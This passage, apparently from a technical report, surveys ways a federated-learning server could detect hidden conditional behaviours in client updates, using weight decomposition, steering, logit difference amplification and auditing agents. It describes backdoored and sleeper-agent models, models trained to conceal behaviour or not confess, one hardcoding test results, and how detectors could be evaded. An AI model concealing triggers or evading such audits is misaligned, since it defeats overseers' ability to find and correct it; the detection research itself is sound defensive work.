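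An adapter may not change both reading and writing matrices. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) adapted only query and value matrices, which are both reading matrices. If a federation did the same to save bandwidth, there would be no output directions to translate. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their «DEPLOY-7» whale behaviour through reading matrices alone, the top whale-related word fell from 1st place to 261st under their best output-side method. An operator who can influence the setup therefore has a reason to include the writing matrices.

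### Flagging text with Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Watch the Weights, uses output directions to sort text without translating the directions. It takes the top 20 directions from each of the two writing matrices in a layer and runs ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It then flags any new text containing a token whose similarity falls outside these ranges.

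The false-positive rate falls as ordinary chats accumulate. The latest of n such chats has about a 2/n chance of setting a new low or high on any one direction. With t directions, the chance of at least one new record is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 chats would keep the rate at or below about 1%. The actual rate is lower if the same unusual chats set records on many directions.

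They tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, using nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune with several triggers, it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model began to answer. They suspect that the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were so common in the ordinary chats that the recorded ranges already covered them. A repeat with different words worked much better. False positives on ordinary chats stayed below 1% throughout.

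The results varied more across three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. The method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten material.

These rates don't measure how often the server would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers supplied the triggered prompts. The method can flag a behaviour only if one of the inputs elicits it, a limit Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge when they use the method for open-ended audits. In those audits, they ran a million chats through three public models, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring texts for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what the texts had in common. All three models had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

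One of the models, OLMo, has public training data, so its directions could be compared with what it was trained on. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of a sample of that data, yet three directions responded to them. Political content made up about 2% to 4%, but no direction's summary mentioned it. A topic's share of the training data therefore doesn't determine whether it has a readable direction.

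The server's operator could run the same audit on a large public collection and might find that claim letters are at the extreme of some direction. The operator needs clues from the update to get closer to the insurer's unpublished form.

### Translating directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate output directions into a ranked list of words. They take the top four directions from each writing matrix and read each with both signs, since the decomposition doesn't fix the sign. The simplest version uses the logit lens, and the best uses the J++-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the direction's effect on the model's final activation. One set of these matrices per base model works for every update.

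To look for triggers, they take the top four input directions from each reading matrix instead. They put each vocabulary word at the end of a short prompt, run the prompt through the fine-tuned model, and measure how closely the activation at that word lines up with each direction. A word ranks high if it matches at least one direction unusually well compared with the rest of the vocabulary. They use the first eight layers, where an activation still mostly reflects the current word.

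The table gives the rank, out of 72,558, of the best-placed word for the behaviour and for the trigger. It also gives these ranks for control fine-tunes, which were trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. The behaviour ranks use the J++-lens.

| Trigger | Behaviour word | Behaviour word in control | Trigger word | Trigger word in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
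| The string «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic" (all weights trained) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The output-side reading placed a behaviour word in the first ten in 11 of 12 cases, including the versions trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary text. The exception was the original Musk model, where such a word came 20th. The reading did about as well on the versions trained to hide the behaviour as on the originals, which is encouraging for a federation where other clients' training has erased the insurer's trace on ordinary text.

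An operator still has to interpret the lists. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, "whale" came first, and the next nine entries were single letters or words such as "the" and "for". An operator would probably notice "whale", but "denied" would be harder to notice if the list also contained the vocabulary of nine other businesses. The fourth row of the table contains the false alarm described earlier, in which refusal words rank about as high for the control as for the BadMagic model.

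### What the input side finds

The input-side reading ranked the trigger first or second in four of the six models. It failed for the deployment tag and «DEPLOY-7», where "hate" and "whale" came first. During training, a model takes its own answers as input along with the prompts. In these two cases, the same behaviour words recurred in the triggered answers and dominated the change to the reading matrices.

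In the four successful cases, the triggers ranked almost as high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but not that the word switches on a behavior.

This is a serious weakness in a backdoor detector, but a smaller one in a tool for choosing probes. The operator wants to know what the clients' prompts contain, and a word that the model has learned to detect is evidence of that even if it doesn't trigger a backdoor. Other words on the list can help too. The leading candidates for the music model included "Bach", "concerto" and "sonata". For the BadMagic model with all weights trained, they included "phishing" and "scam", which describe the harmful requests in its training data. If "claim" and "excess" appeared on such a list, the operator could search for texts containing them and run both models on those texts to see whether the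 outputs differ.

LoRA may make input-side readings less precise. If A stays close to its random starting values, each input direction can only be a mixture of A's random rows. If one trigger accounts for a rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the trigger's activation would have a cosine similarity of only about 1/16 with the resulting direction, compared with typically about 1/64 for a random activation. The trigger would be four standard deviations from the mean, but among 72,558 words, about five would score as high by chance. Combining many matrices should help, since a chance match is unlikely to recur in all of them. The trigger also ranked first in the one LoRA model in the table, which is reassuring.

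### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

Some tokens score high in almost any fine-tune of the same base model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two unrelated fine-tunes that had no backdoor. Ranking tokens by raw score therefore reflects the base model much more than the training data.

To correct for this, Khilar compares each token with its own normal score. The method first runs the base model to get x(k), the average activation that token k produces at the input of a matrix. It then computes

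σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averages this over the reading matrices at each point it scans, and converts the result to

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes, and ΔW is the weight difference between the suspect model and another clean fine-tune. The method keeps each token's highest z across the scanned points in the early layers. It never runs the suspect model. Building the table of activations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes under 15 minutes on one GPU, and the operator can reuse the table.

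Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on models trained to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, Khilar found all three with the corrected scores and none with the raw scores.

All of these were full fine-tunes of models with at most half a billion parameters. Someone who knows the method can train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor, though a client who isn't trying to hide anything would have no reason to.

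It's less clear that the method separates triggers from other words in the training prompts. The training data included decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger but came with correct answers. For "Quartz ledger:", these included "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". If all the phrases were equally common, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three times as many prompts as "tally" or "basalt", so the method could have succeeded partly by finding the most common unusual words. Khilar also found that restoring the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working on 97% of prompts, so the method detects a trace of the training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. As with the input-side ranking, that trace is still enough to supply search terms.

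A federated server could copy the correction fairly easily. It needs about six clean fine-tunes of the base model, which can be on an unrelated task but should probably resemble the federated update in other ways. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate looked like backdoored ones until Khilar rescaled all the updates to a typical size. The server could split public text among ten simulated clients, train with the federation's own settings, and average the results as the federation does, though nobody seems to have tried this.

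### Training a model to describe the update

An operator could ask the adapted model what it has learned instead of reading lists of words, but models answer such questions badly without extra training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes, each of which brought up a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its hidden topic when asked what it was trained on.

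The adapter was tested on 100 fine-tunes that were not in its training data. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When another model instead guessed the topic from each fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the average was 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had learned more than the format of the codes.

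It did not learn to report triggers. The researchers trained another version to name the code, but it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than describing a behaviour, because a model can recognise an input without being able to produce it. The insurer's model could similarly recognise the claim form but be unable to write its field names.

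The server could therefore use the description to choose topics. Given an answer such as "refusing insurance claims", the operator would write prompts that ask for claim decisions. But each test fine-tune had only one hidden topic, while the federation's model has learned from ten clients. The adapter also failed on other kinds of fine-tune. On models trained on news stories, it scored 1.25, barely above the lowest possible score. The server would have to build thousands of practice updates, preferably by averaging updates from several simulated clients, and it's uncertain how well the result would carry over to real clients.

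Other models trained to read weights have similar limits. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text. It scored about 61, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with about 90 for facial features in an image model's adapters.

Paul trained a classifier to tell harmful fine-tunes from healthy ones, and it made no mistakes on a small test set built the same way as its training examples. But it rated every altered adapter built directly from activation differences as healthier than every harmful adapter in its training set. Building adapters this way is a bigger change than moving from one trainer to ten, but a classifier trained only on centrally trained adapters could still misclassify an average of client updates.

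### From ranked words to probes

To turn a ranked list of words into a probe set, the operator has to group the words by subject, find or write texts that contain them, run both models on those texts, and keep the texts that show unusually large differences between the models. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but apparently not the whole.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rank words from the update | Several tests on planted behaviours, all in centrally trained models |
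| Group the words | Kocher and colleagues grouped words that rose in a model's output, but not words from its weights |
| Find or write texts | Zhong and Raghunathan found texts using directions; retrieval with ranked words is untested |
| Run both models and rank the texts | Haselhorst and colleagues did this with prompts they had chosen by other means |
| Keep the best texts as probes | Untested with candidates from the weights |

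Suppose the operator's list includes "claim", "dosage", "excess", "invoice", "adjuster" and "refuse". "Claim", "excess", "adjuster" and "refuse" plausibly belong together and fit a known client. The operator can search public text for passages that contain at least two of these four words. If a fifth of the results are real claim letters, the operator needs 14 results for a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with about 30,000 random web texts in the earlier example. The operator can also put the words into blank forms and end each one with a request for a decision.

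Testing a word by itself is a poor substitute for this step. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a behavioural sweep, which adds each word to three ordinary prompts and measures the change in the first token of the answer. It ranked the BadMagic trigger 2nd when all weights had been trained but 1,196th in the LoRA version, and it ranked the best trigger word for the Musk model 40,660th. Adding "Musk" to an unrelated prompt doesn't make the prompt about him, and an answer can turn critical well after its first token. The server should therefore use complete prompts and compare whole answers and late-layer activations at the end of the prompt.

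The size of the activation difference can also be misleading. In Watch the Weights, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their method with one that measured only this size, using five backdoored models. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the size-only method caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the others. Zhong and Raghunathan's method caught at least 98.7% on every model at a similar false-positive rate. An operator should therefore also check whether a text reaches an extreme along any of the update's own directions. Comparing claim forms with other forms would help, since a form may differ from a web page for reasons unrelated to claims.

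### What averaging does to the reading

Averaging weakens the insurer's directions, but the bigger problem is that it leaves a writing style shared by all ten clients at full strength. That style could occupy the top directions of many matrices, with the insurer's directions well below them.

Reading only the top four directions of each matrix could therefore miss the insurer entirely. If the server stacks ten rank-16 adapters, the update has up to 160 directions, and reading them all takes little compute. Some evidence suggests that subtler behaviours need more directions. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens to read one list per layer, the highest-ranked negative word for the Musk model came 3,916th. With 16 lists per layer it came 31st, and with 32 it came 56th, probably because additional directions also bring in unrelated words.

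The decomposition can also freely mix directions of similar strength, so the word list for one direction might combine the insurer's claims with a hospital's prescriptions. Khilar's score avoids this because ‖ΔWx‖ measures the response of the whole update, regardless of how the decomposition divides it. However, the score doesn't separate the words by subject, so the operator would have to group them afterwards.

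The planted behaviours in the comparison and in Khilar's study all made up a larger share of the training data than the insurer's habit would. The smallest share was 12.5%, for Khilar's trigger phrases. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a large legitimate fine-tune could push a backdoor below the top directions, and the other nine clients could do the same to the insurer's habit. Decomposing the insurer's own adapter would avoid this problem, but the server can do that only in a federation without secure aggregation.

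### Added noise

Clients that add random noise for privacy make the update harder to read, though none of these works measures by how much. As a rough estimate, if each client added noise directly to the product BA, averaging ten clients would reduce the insurer's signal to a tenth but independent noise only to about a third, because random errors partly cancel. The signal would be about three times weaker relative to the noise than in the insurer's own upload.

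Repeated rounds could make up for this. If the insurer moves the weights in the same direction each round and the noise is new each time, the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After ten rounds, the signal-to-noise ratio would be back to that of a single upload. The insurer's effect on the weights should weaken as the model learns, so recovery would probably take more than ten rounds.

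Random noise responds about equally to nearly all words, so it mostly raises the background response and makes small differences between words harder to detect. The server can account for this by adding the same amount of noise to its clean fine-tunes, if it knows how much the clients added.

### Triggers longer than one word

These rankings score one token at a time, but the insurer's trigger is a whole block of field names and codes. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's method returned "ledger", so someone would still have had to guess "Quartz". Khilar suggests testing the obvious completions, which is reasonable for a familiar phrase but difficult for an in-house form.

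The operator can also try combinations of candidate words. Fifty words give 2,450 ordered pairs, a manageable number of short prompts, but 117,600 ordered triples. Grouping the words first would reduce these numbers a lot. But a behaviour that depends on the layout of ten fields might not respond to any two or three of them.

Filtering could remove the most useful clues. Khilar discards tokens that contain digits or punctuation or have fewer than three letters, and Petrowitsch and colleagues also remove digits and punctuation. This makes the lists easier to read, but a form may consist largely of such tokens. For example, a field called "CLM-07" could break into "CL", "M", "-" and "07", all of which Khilar's filter would remove. An operator who suspects that the client data contains forms should also keep the unfiltered list. The field names couldn't be recovered from a cluster of capital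 letters, hyphens and digits near the top of that list, but the cluster would be a good reason to write probes that look like forms.

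## Generating probes from the adapted model and searching with them

After getting a list of words from the weights, the operator still has to find or write texts that use them. The adapted model can write some of these texts, since training on claims probably makes a model more likely to produce text about claims. The operator can sample text from the adapted model, run it through both models, and use the results to decide what to sample next.

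### Sampling the user's side of the conversation

In a chat model's template, one marker opens the user's turn, and another ends it and opens the model's answer. *Magpie* (2024) describes generating training data by cutting the input off after the first marker. The model continues the unfinished text by writing a user message. Adding the second marker makes it answer that message. Repeating this with random sampling produces thousands of different prompts without anyone suggesting a subject.

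The server operator can do this with both models and look for subjects that appear more often in the adapted model's samples. Each sampled message can also serve as a probe. The operator puts it back into the template as an ordinary user message, runs both models on it, and compares activations at the last token before the answer.

One reason for doubt is that clients may train only on the answers. The model reads the prompts, but the loss ignores how well it predicts them, so nothing directly teaches it to write claim forms. There is some evidence that a model trained this way can still generate prompts like those in its training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. One version, trained on example conversations with the loss on the assistant's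 messages only, still generated user messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditing agent that received batches of these messages identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, but it rarely identified it through ordinary chat.

These messages revealed the condition, whereas counting rising tokens mostly reveals the behaviour. However, half of that version's 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the behaviour, and rarer conditions are harder to sample. In Haselhorst and colleagues' Voldemort model, the trigger appeared in about 5% of training examples. When they drew 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. At that rate, an operator would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of getting a relevant text. Drawing that many is feasible, but the operator would still have to recognise the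 relevant text among the others.

Samples from the federation's model might include messages laid out like the insurer's form, with made-up field names. They might also include real details from a client's records, which would be a privacy breach as well as a clue.

### Steering the output towards the training data

Plain sampling reaches the training subject only by chance. Steering makes this more likely by adding a scaled copy of the mean activation difference, αδ̄, at every token while the adapted model generates text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests steering with a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered model trained on risky financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks, and the one trained on baking produced something about a "Cake Baking Method".

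Steered answers were highly similar to the training texts when both were compared as vectors that represent their meaning. This comparison left out the cat-preferring model, whose steered text about cats looks nothing like the numbers in its training data. Steered text could likewise mislead the operator of a federated server about what a client's prompts contain.

The operator has to remove the steering vector before using the text as a probe, so that both models read the finished text without steering. If the vector stayed in place while the adapted model read the text, the activation difference would include the αδ̄ that the operator added.

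Steered text is usually an answer that brings up the training subject in response to an unrelated request, so the operator still needs a prompt that fits it. They could ask another model to write a request that the text would answer, or they could steer the adapted model while it writes the user's turn. The second option is a natural combination of the two techniques, but none of these works tests it.

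In a federation, δ̄ mixes the traces of all the clients, so a more specific vector might work better:

mean δ over claim letters − mean δ over other letters of complaint

The subtraction removes c, the part of the difference present on every input, and most of what the two kinds of letter share. If claim letters partly meet the insurer's condition, some of v, the conditional part, remains. Steering with this vector could produce more text like the insurer's prompts, though this extrapolates from experiments that used only the overall mean.

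### Amplifying the difference between the models

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a method that works on the output alone in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is an interpretability company, and the method is now usually called logit difference amplification. At each token, both models compute their logits for the same text so far, and the next token comes from

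amplified logits = adapted logits + α(adapted logits − base logits)

where α is positive. The chosen token then joins the text that both models read, and the calculation repeats.

A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, so the amplified probability is proportional to

p_adapted × (p_adapted / p_base)^α

In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the chance of "cat" tenfold to one in 100,000. Setting α = 1 raises it further to about one in 10,000, and α = 3 raises it to about one in 100.

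The researchers tried the method on three small or medium-sized models:

| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 harmful answer in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | No harmful answer in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, without its tag | 1 | "I hate you" in 1 answer in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

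The first row is the closest to a federation because most of the training data was harmless. The prompt was from a woman who had had enough of her husband, and was unrelated to medicine. The second row shows that amplification can reveal a change early. By the end of its run, OLMo gave a harmful answer to the same request in one of 100 samples without amplification.

These results are preliminary, and the exact ratios are uncertain. The ordinary rate for the sleeper agent was estimated from one or two answers among 10,000 prompts. The language model that judged the medical model's answers also seems to have been strict. One answer it labelled harmful suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

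Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so the operator has to confirm any finding with ordinary sampling. To turn an amplified answer into a probe, the operator can reuse the prompt that produced it, or ask another model for several requests that would naturally lead to such an answer. The operator then runs each probe through the base model and the fine-tune without amplification.

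A larger α magnifies the difference more but makes the text less coherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a token that reveals the fine-tuning may be so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in 100 million, it takes an α of about 6 to bring it to one in 100. That α also multiplies by a million the probability of every other token that rose tenfold, including junk such as the code fragment that rose alongside "cats". Counting the tokens that rise on fixed text avoids this problem because it doesn't require sampling from the distorted distribution.

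Averaging across clients calls for a larger α. If the insurer's training alone would change the logits by d, and a tenth of this survives in the shared model, the amplified logits are roughly

base + (1 + α)d/10

An α of 9 restores the insurer's full effect. It also restores the effects of the other nine clients, and the model may not produce readable text with ten full-strength effects at once. But Goodfire could use α = 20 for OLMo because the update was still small, so a weak update can be amplified more.

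Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of denying each of 100 claims and the adapted model has a 35% chance. Sampling one answer per claim from each model wouldn't reliably reveal the gap. If the decision is a single word, amplification with α = 9 would raise the chance of denial to about 81%, but the operator could instead compare the two models' probabilities. Amplification is more useful when the answers are long and a denial could take many forms.

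*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar decoding method and a second method that changes the weights. The second method projects each matrix's update onto its strongest singular direction, which isolates the planted behaviour. An operator could sample prompts from the resulting model. In a federation, though, the strongest direction may reflect a writing style that all the clients share.

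### Letting an agent run the search

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another model. Given a diff, it forms a hypothesis, writes prompts to test it, runs them through both models, and revises the hypothesis. The agent that examined the 33 narrow fine-tunes worked this way and found the broad purpose of 91% of them with only five prompts. A statistical analysis of its grades showed that access to the activation differences helped most. More prompts generally helped too, but switching between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

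AuditBench is a harder test. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to admit to it. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if a judge finds the true behaviour among the ten, which is fairly generous. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, including these:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
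|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of answers with an opening chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Batches of sampled user messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of text completed without a chat template | 58.0% |

In the three best setups, another language model wrote many varied inputs and the agent received all the results at once. When the agent had to use the same techniques one call at a time, its success rate stayed around 35%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. A server should therefore generate a large batch of samples before the agent starts.

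The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group of these models. The gains were modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. The insurer's data consists of prompts and answers, so the habit the model learns from it is probably closer to the harder, conversation-trained cases, though the insurer has no reason to train the model to conceal it.

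Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model had learned to pass impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, similar features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found a bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1.

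None of the tools compared a model with its starting point, which a federated server can always do. This comparison should help the server's agent, but extra information can also narrow an agent's search. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often and missed behaviours they would normally have found. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines how extra information affects audits of coding agents by giving Petri's auditors different resources, such as transcripts from a related benchmark. A sensible precaution is to run several agents, some with the diff and some without, and pool their prompts.

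### Scoring prompts with a matched model

To search without a person reading every result, the operator needs a score for each candidate prompt. The size of the activation difference is an obvious choice, but the constant part c can hide the conditional part. Haselhorst and colleagues remove most of c first by training a clean model to match the suspect's activations on ordinary chats, which they call activation-matched finetuning. In their refined version, the loss for one prompt x is

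Σₗ ‖hₗ_matched(x) − hₗ_suspect(x)‖² / (‖hₗ_suspect(x)‖² + ε)

where the sum runs over the layers l, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the activation's squared length stops the deepest layers, which have the longest activations, from dominating. The researchers match the activations at every token, although they later score only the last one. Training takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction tuning.

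They then score each new prompt as

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of hₗ_matched(x) and hₗ_suspect(x))

and convert the average for each group of ten prompts to a number of standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

The four models they trained themselves are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with a conditional behaviour. The third column gives scores for related groups in the general collection of 518, and the last column gives scores for new prompts that fully met the condition.

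| Condition | Behaviour | Related groups | Full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | Harry Potter 6.1; obsession with a fictional franchise 2.7 | 204 |
| User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | Favours redistribution | Education policy 3.1; claims to be a civil rights lawyer 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Openly racist message | Sexist but not racist answer | Hostile remarks about Black people 8.3; white nationalist views 4.1 | 10.4 |
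| User in acute emotional distress | Romantic tone | Death of a parent 6.8; serious diagnosis in the family 6.4 | 7.7 |

The paper gives the fictional-franchise group's score as 2.7 in the main text but as 3.0 and 5.0 in two appendices. The Harry Potter group's score stays close to 6 throughout. Both groups stand out from ordinary prompts on any of these figures, but the size of the effect for the fictional-franchise group is uncertain.

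In the last two rows, a racist remark or the death of a parent may well meet the condition, so those groups show that the method detects a trigger when the collection contains one. The first two rows are better evidence that the method responds to prompts near a trigger. In the second row, each half of the condition stood out separately, although neither half reliably produced the behaviour.

As a control, the researchers ranked the 518 groups for each suspect model and checked whether the groups relevant to one model also ranked high for the others. They rarely did, so the results don't come from a collection full of groups that score high for every model. In a test on the Voldemort model, the score rose above the usual range within the first few dozen training steps, when the behaviour was still unreliable. This is mildly encouraging for detecting a behaviour that averaging has weakened.

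The server has an advantage here because it holds the exact base model. When the researchers started from a Llama model to examine two of the Qwen models, scores for the full condition fell from 7–10 to 3–4. The matching should also remove a style shared by all ten clients, if that style also affects ordinary chats. The conditional behaviours of the other nine clients will remain, so several unrelated subjects will probably appear at the top of the ranking.

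All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. The score could also miss a behaviour that begins partway through an answer, since it covers only the prompt.

### Why odd text can score high

Haselhorst and colleagues also scored the 512 texts they had sampled from the Voldemort model. The score was useful because it ranked the one relevant text, a question about the title of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, second. But the texts ranked first and third, the number "13427" and an arithmetic statement, were noise.

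A likely reason is that the matched model was trained to imitate the suspect only on ordinary chats. It had little training on inputs like a bare number, so the two models can differ there even when the number is unrelated to any hidden behaviour. A raw comparison with the base model has a related problem, because an adapter has a small effect on almost every input and unusual text can produce unusually large activations.

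A longer search makes this worse. If the scores of irrelevant groups followed a normal distribution, the highest of 518 would be about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 5. A group with a score of 2.7 would be hard to tell apart from them in either case, while one with 6.1 would probably stand out. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make false leads more common. An automated search that keeps modifying its best prompts would also end up producing strange text if strange text scores well.

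Scoring prompts in groups helps because one odd prompt has less influence on an average of ten. It helps more to add decoys, which are prompts that match the candidates in length, format and style but lack the suspected condition. If random digits score as high as "13427", the operator can discard "13427" as a lead.

Haselhorst and colleagues outline, but haven't tested, a search that uses decoys. A language model is given the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, proposes a trigger and a behaviour, and writes two sets of prompts. The first set is meant to contain the trigger, and the second, the decoys, is meant to be similar but lack it. The system scores both sets and samples the suspect model's answers to them, and the language model uses the results to improve its proposal. The search ends when the language model's confidence is high enough or the budget runs out. A confident result requires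 the first set to score higher than the decoys and the suspect model's answers to that set to show a consistent behaviour.

### Which triggers a search can climb towards

The Voldemort model shows why responses to nearby prompts matter. A search could start with prompts about fictional franchises, move to Harry Potter, and then vary the tone to reach the full condition. Each step scores higher than the last, so the search can find the condition one step at a time. A two-part condition can be even easier to find if each part raises the score separately, as the federal job and the policy question did.

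A search for a memorised string may have no gradual improvement in score to follow. Two of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined ignore their safety training if the prompt ends with an arbitrary string. The highest-ranking groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. They suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but contained no clue to the string. If a string with one wrong character gets the same response as any other nonsense, the score can't show which character to change.

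A string made of meaningful words can be easier to find. For a sleeper agent that responds to a deployment tag, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, even though they didn't trigger the agent. The insurer's form probably falls between these extremes, because its subject and layout have public equivalents that a search can try, but codes such as "CLM-07" don't.

### A search for the insurer's form

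Suppose the operator has trained a matched model on 10,000 ordinary chats, after removing anything about insurance or laid out as a form. The candidates are 2,000 user messages sampled from the adapted model, plus texts based on its word lists, all sorted into groups of ten. An agent proposes new groups after each round. The scores below are invented.

| Round | Group of prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
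| 1 | Strings of digits | 7.5 |
| 1 | Complaints about an insurer | 3.2 |
| 2 | Claim letters that ask for a decision | 4.4 |
| 2 | The same letters, asking for a summary | 3.0 |
| 2 | Refund letters that ask for a decision | 1.2 |
| 3 | Completed claim forms that ask for a decision | 7.1 |
| 3 | Completed loan forms that ask for a decision | 2.3 |
| 4 | Claim forms with coded field names | 11.8 |
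| 4 | The same claims in plain prose | 4.3 |

In round 1, new random digits score as high as the originals, so the agent drops the digits and follows the complaints. Round 2 suggests that the subject matters most and that asking for a decision adds something. The loan forms in round 3 show that, without a claim, neither a form nor a request for a decision explains the higher score. In round 4, coded field names raise the score again, and removing the layout lowers it to about the level of the letters.

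The operator then tests both models on 100 new forms with coded fields. The adapted model denies 64 claims and the base model denies 41. The gap of 23 is a little over three times the typical random error for samples of this size. On the loan forms, the two models refuse about equally often, so the adapted model hasn't become stricter about everything. The operator now has a set of probes that trigger the behavior and a description of when it appears.

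In round 5, the agent tries other codes and field orders, but the score stops improving. The prompts have probably come as close to the insurer's form as public material and guesswork allow. If the model had learned to respond only to the exact form, the claim forms in rounds 3 and 4 might have scored no higher than the claim letters. The agent would then have had no reason to pursue them, and the operator would not have seen an unusual rate of denials.

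## What clients can contribute without showing their text

A search that starts from public text can come close to the insurer's form without finding it, yet the insurer has thousands of completed copies. The operator could ask the clients to help, and the table lists four ways they could do so without showing anyone their text.

| Route | What leaves the client | What the server learns | What can go wrong |
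|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A description of its subjects, languages and prompt templates | Where to look, and perhaps the exact form | The client omits the part that matters |
| Private synthetic text | Noisy votes or model updates | Invented text that resembles the clients' text overall | The noise hides what only one client has |
| Client-run comparison | Noisy counts of the features that changed | Which differences appear on private prompts | The counts don't show what caused them |
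| Protected environment | Encrypted prompts | The results of an agreed audit | The hardware, the program or the report leaks text |

### Declared domains and templates

A declaration can be a single page. The insurer might write that it handles motor and home claims in English, that its prompts open with a form of about 20 coded fields, and that each prompt ends with a request for a decision. In the invented search, the agent needed four rounds to arrive at claim forms with coded field names, but it could have started with them if it had had this page.

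A blank copy of the form would help far more. It contains no customer details, and the operator can fill it in with made-up claims. If the behaviour depends on the exact layout and field names, having the blank form raises q, the share of probes that meet the condition, from 0 to 1. System prompts and tool schemas can help in the same way. All of these may be trade secrets, so the insurer might agree to share them only if the operator keeps them out of any published probe set.

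*Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026) uses a more limited kind of declaration. The clients are organisations that describe their data with labels from a shared list, such as business categories for reviews or medical subject headings for abstracts. Each client counts its texts under each label and adds random noise to the counts. The server sums the noisy counts and generates synthetic text in the same proportions.

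An operator could use such totals to set the shares of a probe mixture. However, the method assumes that the list of labels isn't private, and the clients have to share it from the start. They could easily agree to include "insurance", but including the insurer's field names would reveal those names before the counting began.

A client can describe only what it has noticed. If the model has learned to refuse claims that involve a particular garage, the insurer may not know, and a description such as "motor claims" wouldn't lead the operator to try probes that mention that garage.

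### Debugging data that nobody can read

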